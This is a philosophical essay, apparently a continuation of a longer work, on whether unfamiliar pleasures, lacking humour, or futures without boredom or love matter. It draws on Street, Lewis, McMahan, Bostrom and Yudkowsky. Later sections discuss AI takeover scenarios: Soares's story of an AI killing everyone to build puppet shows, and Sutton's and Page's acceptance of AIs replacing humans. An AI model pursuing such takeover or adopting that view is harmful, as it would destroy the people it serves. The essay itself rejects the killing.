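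The anti-realist's position has not changed, however. The commenter admitted that a species bent on torturing as many children as possible could have a morality with no internal contradictions, and that no experiment would refute it. So if the aliens knew exactly how torture feels and still didn't care, an anti-realist could again deny that they had missed any fact. The difference here is that beings who have never suffered are hard to imagine having such full knowledge. They would more likely think of pain as an alarm that signals damage to the body, as a smoke detector signals a fire. An alarm can be loud and urgent without being bad for the house. If they think of pain this way, they are wrong about what happens to the victim, and an anti-realist can say so.

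The example poses the biggest problem for the similarity view when humans are the ones who lack the sense. Suppose some creature can suffer in a way that no human can. Its misery is nothing like pain, grief or fear, but the creature desperately wants it to stop. On the similarity view, a person who caused this misery for fun would be doing little or nothing wrong.

A defender of the similarity view might answer that desperately wanting an experience to stop is already an important likeness to human suffering. That is a good answer, and it means the creature's suffering still counts as bad. But it also removes most of what was distinctive about the view. If this one likeness is enough even though the creature's suffering differs from ours in every other way, the view amounts to saying that suffering is bad.

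### What could make the humourless species wrong?

If the species really is mistaken about the value of amusement, and not just about how it feels, something must make it mistaken. Hedonist realists have the most straightforward answer, that amusement is pleasant and pleasure is good whatever anyone thinks. Neil Sinhababu defends this view in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* by appealing to introspection, which is attending to an experience to see what it is like. He argues that when we attend to a pleasure, we notice that it is good in the same way we notice that a sound has volume. Since introspection is reliable about volume, he argues, we should trust it about goodness too, as Galileo trusted a telescope that had worked on Earth when he pointed it at the sky.

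Other ways of forming moral beliefs are less reliable. People in different ages have disagreed about slavery, the treatment of animals and even genocide, so whatever produced their opinions must often have produced false ones. Sinhababu concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing, and suggests that goodness is pleasure, as water is H2O. On this view, any pleasures that a being unlike us has are good, though it may be hard to tell whether it has any.

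On this account, an unfamiliar pleasure is worth as much as an equally strong familiar one, and its value doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Facts about experience can be objective in this way even though we often call experience "subjective". As Sinhababu (2024) points out in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, "subjective" here means "internal to the mind" and doesn't imply that the facts depend on anyone's attitude to them.

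His further argument starts from the idea that a good event is one that should please every possible being with moral feelings, including hobbits. He thinks feelings represent the world, as sight does, so a feeling is as it should be when it is accurate. Creatures differ enormously in what pleases them, but he argues that they could all be accurately pleased about pleasure itself. A pleasant feeling about someone's pleasure is accurate because it is the same sort of thing as its object, just as a quotation is accurate because it repeats the words it quotes. This argument relies on one pleasure being like another, but the being that has the pleasure needn't resemble a human.

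Both arguments depend on steps that many philosophers would resist. A feeling of delight may not represent anything as a picture does, and the comparison with volume assumes a lot. When I attend to a pleasure, I notice that it feels good to me. It is less clear that I notice that it is good simpliciter, so that a stranger has a reason to want me to have it. Joe Carlsmith objects to any argument that we are directly acquainted with the value of pleasure. He argues that if this value is something over and above the pleasure, appealing to direct acquaintance doesn't explain how we could detect it. Sinhababu avoids this objection by saying that goodness is nothing over and above pleasure. But then his opponents can accept everything we learn about pleasure by introspection and still ask why it should be called goodness.

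### Evolution and the badness of pain

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, doubts that any value is independent of our attitudes. She begins with natural selection, which favoured creatures inclined to protect themselves and their young over creatures drawn to danger. This would explain why people everywhere tend to think they should stay alive, put their own children before strangers and return favours. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that helping is called for when an ally has groomed them or shared food with them.

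Realists have to explain how this history is related to the moral facts they believe in. If there is no relation, then evolution pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and many of them could be correct only by an amazing coincidence. Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who were good at perceiving moral facts. Street thinks this is poor science, because caring for one's children leads to more surviving children whether or not it is a moral fact that one should, so biologists can leave such facts out of the explanation. She concludes that things are valuable because creatures value them. She acknowledges that the evolutionary story is speculative and that her conclusion depends on its being roughly right.

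Pain looks like the realist's best counterexample, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street replies that this depends on what we mean by "pain". If the word just means a certain sensation, the kind that comes with cuts and broken bones, then a whole species might enjoy pain as we enjoy a massage. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him like the sensation. He should still let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it.

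Now suppose that a sensation counts as pain only if it moves the creature to avoid or stop it. Street finds this definition plausible, and some medical cases support it. After certain drugs or operations, patients have reported the same sensation as before but said it no longer bothered them. On this definition, pain may always be bad, but its badness depends on the sufferer's dislike of it. Street thinks a parallel argument works for pleasure.

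Realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit can fairly answer that they never meant to deny this. They can agree that a sensation has to be disliked to be painful and still hold that pain is bad whatever anyone believes about it. So part of the dispute is about how independent of our minds value must be for a view to count as realism.

Either way, the example is a problem for the similarity view. If a species had exactly our sensation of a burn but loved it, its experience would match ours in sensation and be the opposite in reaction. Judging by sensation, we would have to pity creatures that enjoy what they feel. It is more sensible to judge by their reaction, and we should then do the same for creatures whose sensations are unlike any of ours. The reaction doesn't require sophisticated thought, because the dislike Street has in mind is an unreflective push or pull that a bear could feel.

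The alien's own attitude therefore makes a sensation a pleasure for the alien, but this does not establish that we have any reason to promote that pleasure. On the version of anti-realism that Street uses as her main example, a person's reasons depend on the judgements they would keep in reflective equilibrium, that is, after testing all their evaluative judgements against one another. If I would still care about alien pleasures after this test and you would not, I have a reason to promote them that you lack.

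### Whose attitudes count?

David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposed that something is a value if and only if we would value it under ideal conditions. By valuing a thing, he meant wanting to want it. For example, a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes desires them but doesn't value them. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that the ideal conditions involve imaginative acquaintance, so what matters is whether we would value the thing if we could fully imagine it.

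This theory supports the similarity view less than it may seem to. It ties value to human attitudes, at least when humans are speaking, but it doesn't require those attitudes to favour human-like experiences. If we could fully imagine an alien joy, we might well want to want it, for ourselves or for the aliens. Lewis also denied that our beliefs about value are automatically true. So a person who dismisses the alien joy without imagining it may be wrong about its value, even though value depends on the attitudes of people like her.

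But she may be unable to imagine the alien joy. Lewis argued elsewhere that no description can teach us what a new kind of experience is like. She might need a different brain to experience that joy, and it would be debatable whether she was still one of "us" with one.

It is also unclear who "we" are. According to Nolan, the answer depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and in the extreme case a speaker may be talking only about what is valuable for himself. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, considers how such theories should handle cases where our responses fail to converge. If one fully informed person responds favorably to the alien joy and another doesn't, it might be a value when the first speaks but not when the second does. Lewis said his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had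 been different, but he admitted it comes "too close for comfort".

Peter Railton, an American philosopher, looked instead to the person whose good is at issue. In 1986 he argued that nothing can be good for someone if it would leave her completely cold even when she was rational and fully aware of it. If we extend this requirement to aliens, an unfamiliar pleasure can be good for an alien only if the alien would find it attractive, and our own lack of interest is irrelevant. Likewise, jokes would do a humourless species no good if they could never appeal to it. The paperclip machine meets the requirement if pursuing something is enough, but an unfeeling machine does not if a being must feel drawn to what it pursues.

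Railton's demand applies only to what is good for someone, not to what is simply good. So a defender of the similarity view could accept that alien pleasures are good for aliens but insist that they add little to the value of the world. The defender would need a further reason for that second claim, and Railton's account of a person's good does not supply one.

Perfectionists base a being's good on its nature instead of its attitudes. Thomas Hurka took human nature to consist of the properties essential to us as living things, and gave rationality a central place. Richard Kraut thinks that living things do well when they flourish. On his view, humans flourish by developing and exercising their mental, emotional, physical and social powers, and plants can flourish in a more limited way.

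For a perfectionist, an unfamiliar pleasure is good for an alien if it is part of exercising the alien's own powers. Such a pleasure could be central to the alien's good, while one just like human amusement might do the alien no good if it were unrelated to the alien's nature. Hurka also rejected the idea that our good lies in whatever is distinctive of humans, because what is distinctive depends on which other species happen to exist. If we discovered rational aliens, human reasoning would no longer be distinctive, but it would be just as good for us. This is also a reason not to use likeness to humans to judge what is good for other beings.

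Perfectionism has its own difficulty with strange pleasures. Suppose a creature enjoys a sensation that develops none of its powers. A strict perfectionist has to say that the sensation does the creature no good, which is hard to believe if the creature is overjoyed. But this objection is that perfectionists give too little weight to pleasure, and it applies just as much to a human who enjoys sunbathing.

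### Caring about feelings we do not share

Lila's anti-realism, on which nothing is valuable unless somebody values it, doesn't lead back to the similarity view. Even if we are the ones doing the valuing, we can value experiences that we wouldn't enjoy ourselves. A mother who hates heavy metal can buy her son a concert ticket because she wants him to have a wonderful evening. She cares about how the evening feels to him, and she doesn't have to share his taste or even be able to imagine what he hears in the noise.

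An anti-realist can have the same concern for an alien. She can want experiences to feel good to whoever has them, whatever else they are like, without having to believe in moral facts. She doesn't have to care about the switch, because it feels nothing. She also doesn't have to claim that an indifferent person has made an error, though she can argue with him, try to get him to imagine what the alien goes through, and stop him from hurting it.

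Lewis's own framework allows for this. Nolan reports that Lewis distinguished between pursuing a value, or trying to have it oneself, and promoting it, or trying to make it common in the world. For example, a person might pursue bravery and promote a world with as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. But Lewis rejected a universalistic ethics as "a betrayal of our particular affections", and somebody who shares his outlook may put family and friends well ahead of aliens. She can do so because she is attached to them, while still believing that an alien's agony is as bad as her own.

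An anti-realist can also criticise the similarity view by appealing to the other values of the person who holds it. Street describes a man who thinks that members of some other group deserve worse treatment because they belong to it. On the theory she is illustrating, he is mistaken if he would give up that judgement after testing it against the rest of his values. Lila's preference for similar minds would likewise have to be tested against Lila's other values, including a reluctance to count people in Africa for less than Americans. If the reluctance would survive the test and the preference would not, Lila is wrong by Lila's own standards.

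## Is a mind worse off for lacking a good it has never known?

Imagine an alien who has close friends, absorbing work and plenty of pleasure, but who, like everyone else of her kind, has never found anything funny. Suppose nothing else makes up for this, so her life contains a little less good than it would if she could enjoy a joke. It may still sound odd to call her unfortunate.

McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, distinguishes an individual's level of well-being from its fortune, which is how well its life is going by some suitable standard. In his view, a dog has a fairly low level of well-being because it has no access to goods such as creative achievement or the higher forms of knowledge. The dog may still be flourishing, though a human adult at the same level would be very badly off. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart is said to have left his cat asleep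 in his favourite armchair because he pitied it for not being a person, but hardly anyone else thinks that being a cat is bad luck.

### What should we compare her with?

McMahan thinks most people judge an animal's fortune by its species. By this standard, a being is unfortunate if its well-being falls far below what the normal capacities of its species make possible. Our alien is not unfortunate, because nobody of her kind can be amused. She might be unfortunate if she had been born without a sense of humour into a species whose members were often amused, even if her experiences were the same.

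McMahan rejects the view that an animal's fortune should be judged by what is normal for its species. He imagines that scientists give a chimpanzee the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. After some years, brain damage returns it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among the others. By the species standard, this "Superchimp" is no worse off than its companions, but McMahan thinks it has plainly suffered a terrible loss. He then imagines that enhanced chimpanzees breed until they outnumber the ordinary ones. By the same standard, the ordinary chimpanzees would now be unfortunate, although nothing in their lives had changed.

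McMahan prefers to measure a being against its own potential, but finds it hard to say what that potential includes. If it includes everything the being could have been born with, then all of us may be unfortunate, since genetic engineering might have made us cleverer. If it includes only the capacities the being has actually had, then a baby whose brain damage stops it from ever developing has lost nothing. He settles, with reservations, on the highest capacities that a being has had or had the native potential to develop. By this measure, an alien who lost her sense of humour in an accident is unfortunate, but one who never had the potential for it is not, whatever the rest of her species is like.

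On this view, a human born with a severe cognitive disability, who never had the potential for more, would not be unfortunate either, which many people find very hard to accept. "Native" potential is also hard to define. If eye transplants were routine, we would say that someone born blind from defective eyes had the potential to see. So if a simple operation could give the alien a sense of humour, perhaps she already has the potential for one. McMahan admits that he can't draw the line between potential that is native and potential that isn't.

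A third standard is the best life that any being could have. Every creature we know of falls short of that, and McMahan points out that we don't think ourselves unfortunate because we are not gods. He would be better off if he could walk on walls, as flies can, but nobody pities him because he can't. We can use the best possible life to measure how much the alien is missing, but it gives us no more reason to pity her than to pity ourselves.

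Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that we don't have to choose between species and individual potential. McMahan's later book *The Ethics of Killing* allows that we can also judge people's fortune by comparing them with groups such as their nation or social class, and Grau asks why their species should be the one group left out. In Grau's view, the Superchimp is deprived relative to its own potential, and a human born with a severe cognitive disability is deprived relative to other humans. An alien born without humour into a laughing species would likewise be deprived relative to its species, but our alien is deprived in neither way.

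Some of our pity for the odd one out may be pity for their loneliness. McMahan describes someone who wakes to find that everybody else has become far more intelligent overnight. He would be unfortunate, partly because the others would leave him behind. But if he lived in a small colony on a distant planet and heard that this had happened on Earth, he probably wouldn't think that he and his fellow colonists had become unfortunate. Our alien isn't left out either, as it would be if it sat through dinner while everyone else laughed.

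### Is lacking humour like having a disability?

Philosophers have argued about a similar question concerning disability. They have most often treated it as a standard example of unchosen disadvantage, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice*. *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (Barnes 2014) defends the opposing "mere-difference" view that disability makes a person different but does not by itself make her worse off. She may still be worse off because other people treat her badly or design buildings that she can't enter.

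The obvious reply is that a disability takes away options. McMahan mentions people born blind, who can't see an Alpine landscape, and people who get nothing from music. Defenders of the mere-difference view can answer that many ordinary traits rule things out too. Men can't give birth, and two women can't have a child who is biologically related to both of them, but we don't conclude that being male or gay makes a life worse. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks any missing option must lower a person's welfare, but it leaves open whether some missing options do, especially when nothing takes their place.

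Critics also object that if disability were a mere difference, it would be permissible to cause it and wrong to cure it. Barnes replies that neither follows. For example, making a person disabled without her consent interferes with her life, and adapting to a disability can be hard even if living with one is not. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu responded that these reasons don't explain their conviction that causing disability is wrong. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes says they have misunderstood her view. *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* argues for reading the opposing view as a claim only about likelihood, that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without it. On this reading, many disabled people could have better lives than they would have had otherwise.

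The comparison with the alien is imperfect. Disabled people usually live in societies that others have built to suit themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of any disadvantage comes from the disability. The alien lives in a society without comedy, where nobody thinks less of her for not laughing. Some disabled people have also lived with and without their disability and can compare the two, while the alien can report only that her life is good. So the debate gives us a reason not to assume that a missing good makes her life worse overall, but we would need to know what else is in her life to find out whether it does.

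### Does her contentment settle the matter?

The alien says that she is perfectly happy and has no wish to find things funny. But this may be an adaptive preference, one that a person has formed to fit what she can get. The fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Similarly, a woman whose family kept her out of school may say that she never wanted to read. We would be wrong to conclude that she has lost nothing by being illiterate, because she might have wanted very much to read if anyone had given her the chance.

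The alien isn't in quite this position. She didn't give up on jokes after failing to get them, and nobody kept them from her. But her contentment is no better evidence about what she is missing, because she would be just as content whether amusement was wonderful or dull. It does show that she isn't suffering from the lack, and such suffering is much of what we usually fear when we call someone deprived.

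How much this matters depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist can count the alien's happiness in full, since a pleasure is no less pleasant because the person enjoying it knows of nothing better. The hedonist will add only that the alien could perhaps have had more. The case is harder for a desire theorist, because the alien's present desires reflect what she knows. Asking what she would want if she fully understood amusement raises the same problem as Lewis's theory, because she may be unable to imagine amusement.

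We should be equally careful about pitying people from the outside. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) reports that many able-bodied people think life would not be worth living if they became paraplegic, while most people who have become paraplegic find life worth living. Outsiders apparently underestimate how well people adapt. People who have become paraplegic have known both conditions, which is what Mill required of a competent judge. Someone could object that their view too is only adaptation, but it would be strange to trust instead the guesses of people who have known only one condition.

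### Are we missing something too?

Bostrom is mainly concerned with goods that humans lack. He defines a "posthuman" as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. He considers three such capacities: health over a long life, emotion, and cognition, which he takes to include the ability to appreciate humour and music. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, though he accepts that others would be wretched.

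He compares us to children who can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. There may be emotions our brains can't produce that we would value enormously if we had them. He also describes a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon, and suggests that such a vast country probably contains great riches. In the same way, the range of lives open to posthumans is far larger than ours, and it would be surprising if all the best ones were in our small part of it.

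The valley argument is reasonable, but a large unexplored country probably contains great dangers as well. The argument gives us reason to expect that very good unfamiliar lives are possible, but it doesn't help us recognise one. Bostrom has a second argument that relies less on imagination. Musically gifted people seem at least as keen to become more musical as other people are, and he thinks the same holds for other mental abilities. If each improvement within the human range is worth having, it would be odd for the benefits to stop exactly where that range ends. He admits that the evidence for this pattern of keenness is largely anecdotal, and gifted people may have been keener from the start.

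None of this makes us unfortunate now. Like the alien, we may be missing a great deal without being deprived of it. Bostrom says that if people normally grew up to become posthuman, we would see failing to do so as a misfortune, just as we do when a child fails to develop normal adult abilities. That fits McMahan's remark about gods.

### Would she be better off with a sense of humour?

The alien might refuse a safe operation that would let her enjoy jokes, and most humans would refuse one that removed their sense of humour. Both may have good reasons, but they may also just prefer what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which students received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate and could then swap. Because the gifts were assigned at random, about half the students should have wanted to swap, but around 90 per cent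 kept what they had. They may have grown fond of their gifts, which isn't a mistake, but other studies suggest that people also misjudge an option as better because it is the status quo.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. When people think it would be bad to increase something, we ask whether it would be good to decrease it. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present amount is best, since most amounts are not. Suppose a drug would make humans more easily amused, and you object that people would laugh at funerals. If you wouldn't prefer a drug that made them less easily amused, you need a reason to think that our present sense of humour is about right.

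You could give several reasons for keeping our sense of humour as it is. One is that natural selection has already adjusted it to suit us, although Bostrom and Ord reply that selection favours reproduction, which often conflicts with happiness. Others are that the change would be hard to get used to, or might go wrong. To account for such difficulties and risks, they add a second test. Their example is intelligence, but the test works for humour too. Suppose a chemical in the water dulls everyone's sense of humour, and doctors restore it with a permanent treatment. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and people are about to find life funnier than anyone ever has. If you wouldn't put the chemical back, you have some reason to think that the treatment would have been a good idea even without the chemical.

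The test works less well for the alien. She has no sense of humour, so we can't ask whether she should have less. Giving her one would also be a large change, and Bostrom and Ord say that their test is less decisive for large changes. But suppose her people had acquired a sense of humour and lived with it for a generation. If they would then refuse to give it up, their present refusal to acquire it looks more like attachment to what they know than a judgement about humour. Such attachment can still matter to a person's welfare. If her friendships depend on a solemnity that joking would spoil, a sense of humour could leave her worse off.

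### Can a humourless life go just as well?

So far we have assumed that a life without amusement, and with nothing in its place, contains less welfare. Two philosophers who write about animals disagree about this sort of assumption. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals* (2019), holds that beings with richer capacities can have more welfare. A person can have deeper relationships and greater achievements than a mouse, so a person's life can go better than the best possible life for a mouse. Tatjana Višak, in *Capacity for Welfare across Species* (2022), argues that animals with very different capacities can fare equally well, because we should judge each one's welfare relative to what it is capable of.

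Suppose that a human could reach a level of 100 but is disappointed in love and work and has reached only 60. The alien could reach 50 and has reached 45. On Kagan's view, the human has more welfare. On the simplest version of Višak's view, the alien is doing much better, because she has reached 90 per cent of her potential and the human only 60 per cent.

Now a surgeon gives the alien a sense of humour. Her maximum rises to 60, and once she has discovered jokes she reaches 54. She has gained nine points on Kagan's view but nothing on the relative view, since 54 is still 90 per cent of 60. If nobody ever tells her a joke, she stays at 45, which is now only 75 per cent of her maximum, so on the relative view the surgeon has made her worse off by giving her an ability she never uses. McMahan accepts a similar result, but only for fortune. He says that enhancing a person's capacity for well-being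 while leaving his actual state the same would make him worse off.

The alien seems to gain something when she spends her evenings laughing and loves it. A defender of the relative view could compare the operation to making someone thirsty and then giving him water, which satisfies a need he would have been fine without. The comparison is imperfect because the alien didn't crave jokes before hearing any, and amusement can delight someone who wasn't missing it.

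Bostrom considers a similar view, that a thriving human may do as well as a thriving posthuman, just as a thriving clover does as well as a thriving rhododendron. He replies that we speak of a plant's good only metaphorically, while a person can have an interest in things beyond her present way of life. The same reply applies to the alien, if she could come to care about amusement.

Kagan's view is also uncomfortable, since it ranks a disappointed human above an alien who has nearly everything she could want. McMahan's distinction makes this easier to accept, because we can say that the human has more well-being and the alien has better fortune. Kagan's view also does not favour humans as such. If the alien's other capacities could take her to 150 without humour, she could have a better life than any human.

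## Would a future without humour, boredom or love be worth less?

The alien who has never been amused can have an excellent life, and so can everyone she knows. A future full of such beings might still be worse than one with humour, because the value of a world may depend on more than how well its inhabitants are doing. Humour is a fairly small thing to lose. A future could also lack love, or boredom with endless repetition, and its inhabitants would then differ from us in nearly everything they did.

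In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued that a future could lose almost all its value by lacking just one such thing. He claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals", which are roughly the standards we use to revise our morals. He doesn't require future experiences to resemble ours closely, though his claim can sound like the similarity view applied to the whole universe. In the same essay he says he has no problem with a galaxy of strange beings who look nothing like him and pursue pleasures he can't begin to empathise with, and he thinks that is what the future looks like if things go right.

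These two claims are compatible because the first is about what a powerful mind cares about and the second is about what experiences are like. Human values can bring about experiences that don't resemble ours. For example, people who want all kinds of minds to flourish might fill a galaxy with joys unlike any of ours, while a machine that wanted only paperclips would not.

### Losing one ingredient

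Yudkowsky wants a civilisation of sentient beings who learn, discover and choose freely, and whose experiences are enjoyable, varied and connected to something outside their own heads. He claims that some of these features are so important that a future lacking even one of them would be worth nothing, however much it had of the others.

Yudkowsky's claim requires at least some of the ingredients to combine in an unusual way, closer to multiplication than addition, though he doesn't put it in these terms. Suppose a future scores ten on each of five ingredients. If we add the scores, losing one ingredient reduces the total from fifty to forty. If we multiply them instead, losing any one ingredient reduces the result to zero.

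If a very powerful AI cares about every ingredient of a valuable future except one, it will shape the future to get what it cares about, and it will have no reason to add the missing ingredient later. It would be unlikely to realise that its aims are worthless and change them, as people often expect of a superintelligent being, because its only standard for judging those aims comes from the aims themselves.

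Yudkowsky gives three examples. In the first, a mind has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. In the second, a mind wants the feelings that humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. In the third, the discoveries are real but the mind that makes them feels nothing, so nobody enjoys them.

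A hedonist will object strongly only to the third example, although she can complain about the second if the friend exists and needed the help. The second is also hard for a desire theorist to object to. Unlike the woman whose friends laughed at her joke out of pity, Yudkowsky's mind wants only the feeling, and it gets what it wants. A desire theorist has to say that the mind's life is going well, unless the mind would want real friends on reflection. An objective-list theorist can say that love and knowledge are good for the mind and that it has neither.

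Someone who thinks a future without humour, boredom or love would be bad may worry that nobody would feel anything, that there would be too little variety, or that nothing could replace the goods we have now. These worries need separate answers.

### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether the third example is possible, since it requires a mind that can make genuine discoveries without being conscious. If it is possible, it is the most convincing of the three. Arguably, the discoveries have value even if nobody enjoys them, as an unseen Vermeer painting might, but that would be little comfort if the universe contained nothing else of value.

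Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider this a serious danger. They discuss it in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They call their values cosmopolitan and say they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They think locking civilisation into the values of 21st-century humans for ever would be dystopian, and they want humanity to build minds that surpass it one day.

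They worry that a superintelligent AI might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares illustrates this with a story in which an engineer feels reassured because an AI's values are unlikely to be simple. The AI then kills everyone and turns galaxy after galaxy into puppet shows. The puppets never repeat themselves, so the shows are complex, as the engineer hoped. But the AI never had any feelings and took itself apart long ago, so the shows have no audience and do nobody any good.

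The story assumes a mind could be clever enough to conquer galaxies yet feel nothing. Someone who thinks consciousness comes with high intelligence will find the story less worrying, though a conscious AI might still fill the universe with things no one enjoys.

A cosmopolitan cannot welcome every possible set of goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most possible minds don't care about variety or about other minds. If one of these gained control of everything, it would use up the resources other civilisations needed, including civilisations a cosmopolitan would have loved to meet. Yudkowsky and Soares would be happy for a few such minds to exist among many others in the distant future, with suitable safeguards, but they object to giving one of them absolute power.

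Soares has also described a range of aliens we might encounter. At one end are beings that turn galaxies into something worthless, as a paperclip machine would. At the other are "brethren", who like completely different things from us but in a way that we would be right to celebrate. He thinks many aliens could fall in between, and he is unsure how good their civilisations would be. He treats consciousness as a separate question, so a species could count as brethren without feeling anything. He finds it plausible that, if unfeeling aliens had a strange culture and made fascinating conversation partners, we would prefer a universe containing them to one where we never met any aliens.

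This is surprising from someone who finds the puppet shows bleak. One explanation is that we would be there to enjoy the aliens' company, while nobody is there to enjoy the puppets. If so, the unfeeling aliens are valuable in the way a good book is, and a universe containing only them would lack that value.

Some people are much more relaxed about machines replacing us. The supplement quotes Richard Sutton, an AI researcher who pioneered reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. He says that we replaced many predecessors and that it is arrogant to think our form should live for ever. The New York Times reported a similar argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win, and he called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans.

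Sutton and Page have a good reply to the similarity view. If human form has no special value, a future without it could be as good as ours or better. But this doesn't show that any particular successor would be an improvement. The winner of Page's competition would be whatever was best at gaining resources, even if it never enjoyed anything. A person who asks whether the machines would be happy isn't favouring her own species, since she could ask the same about human descendants.

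Killing everyone alive would also be wrong, however good their successors were. Yudkowsky and Soares say that murdering people who stand in the way of your vision is what a supervillain does. Most of us would agree, even if we were sure that the machines would have wonderful lives. So someone could share Sutton's hope for what comes after humans but be horrified by how he imagines it coming about.

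### Why a capable mind might never be bored

In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, though he calls any such list a fool's errand. He says we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these three. Humour is not among them, though sympathy covers some of what we value in love.

He doesn't think all repetition is bad. We wouldn't want to get bored with breathing, because we can't avoid repeating it and everything else we do depends on it. We also wouldn't want to get bored with changing our minds in response to evidence, because this can lead to an immense number of different discoveries. He thinks we should seek novelty between these two extremes. Playing one level of a video game forever should bore us, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. Roughly, an activity is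 new as long as we are learning something from it.

He illustrates this with a conscious chess computer that can't see how its own program works. Every game seems different to it, so it is content. Then it gains access to the program, watches itself run the same routine to evaluate every position, and feels that it has been doing one thing all along. Yudkowsky calls this a small, unreasonable fear of his own and points out that understanding roughly how learning works hasn't made him bored with learning. One reader added that a musician can spend a lifetime analysing a Bach partita and still love playing it.

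Many people assume that any intelligent mind would have something like boredom. A mind that always repeats the best thing it has found will never find anything better, so it has to try something new occasionally. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A woman who moves to a new city and expects to eat out ten thousand times should try plenty of restaurants early on, because if she returns every night to the first one she likes, she will probably miss a better one.

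Yudkowsky accepts the trade-off but denies that it leads to human boredom. The woman could try two hundred restaurants, choose the best and eat there for the rest of her life. After that, trying another restaurant would usually mean a worse dinner. A human would tire of the place within weeks, because humans keep wanting novelty for its own sake. A paperclip machine would do a lot of research at first, do less as discoveries became rarer, and then use its best method over and over.

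He thinks that evolution gave us boredom because it led our ancestors to explore, and that we now want novelty even when it serves no further purpose, much as people enjoy sex while using birth control. Aliens with a different history might not have evolved boredom.

The reply works best if the world stays the same. Restaurants close and chefs leave, so a sensible diner would keep checking for somewhere better. Likewise, a mind in a changing world could never completely stop exploring. But occasional checks provide much less novelty than people want, and a mind could make these checks without feeling bored, just as it might look for mistakes in its assumptions without feeling mirth. So Yudkowsky is probably right that a capable mind could do without boredom, but its life might still be worse without it.

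### Is the thousandth repetition worth as much as the first?

Some people would welcome a future of repeated pleasure. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason why we shouldn't collapse into "orgasmium", an imagined substance that only feels pleasure, once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Carlsmith reports that several of his friends have values that allow for endless repetition of the best experience, or for life in an experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they want without contact with reality.

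It is easy to judge this view unfairly because we imagine getting tired of reliving one experience for ever, but the mind in Yudkowsky's example never does. A man with severe memory loss might hear his daughter play the same song every afternoon and be as delighted each time as if he had never heard it before. It would be strange to tell her that only the first afternoon did him any good.

If exact repetition removed the value or disvalue of an experience, a thousand identical burnings would be no worse than one. A defender of variety could reply that repetition cancels only the value of good experiences, but we would need a reason to believe this.

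A more plausible view is that each repetition keeps its value and variety adds more. We would rather have a library of a thousand different novels than a thousand copies of one, but this comparison exaggerates the loss from repetition, because a reader needs only one copy, while someone enjoys every one of the thousand afternoons. On this view, a future of one repeated experience would be worse than it could have been, perhaps much worse, but still worth something. It would be worth nothing, as Yudkowsky claims, only if nothing else could have value without variety.

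Welfarists may doubt that variety adds anything. Variety is good for people who get bored, because it keeps them happy and interested. If nobody gets bored, it is hard to say whom variety would benefit. Any value it had would have to be goodness simpliciter, like that of the unseen Vermeer. I may feel that a universe with a million kinds of joy is more wonderful than a universe with one, but part of this feeling may come from my pleasure in imagining it.

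It is also hard to say when two experiences are the same. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who find a game new whenever the pixels change shade, so most of their civilisation would seem repetitive to us. Other aliens might get bored so easily that after watching one human for a day, they would see no point in watching the rest of us. We might think that they never stick with anything long enough to get good at it. If human boredom sets the standard for variety, likeness to us affects value after all. Yudkowsky's test of whether someone is learning something new depends less on human taste, since other species could apply it to themselves.

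Even humans differ in how much novelty they want. One commenter thought that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, and that they want new cars for status rather than novelty. Another compared people who play Mario Kart thousands of times with people who need every new Final Fantasy game. If the two groups divided the universe's resources equally, the Mario Kart players could enjoy themselves for longer, because their kind of fun uses fewer resources. It seems unfair to tell these players that their last thousand races were worthless because they learned nothing from them.

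### How much may a mind's values differ from ours?

Each of Yudkowsky's three minds completely lacks an ingredient. Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's objection that these are quite specific ways of differing slightly from us. A car without brakes is very dangerous, but it doesn't follow that a car with slightly worn brakes is almost as dangerous. Yudkowsky also claims more generally that if we began to alter an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly.

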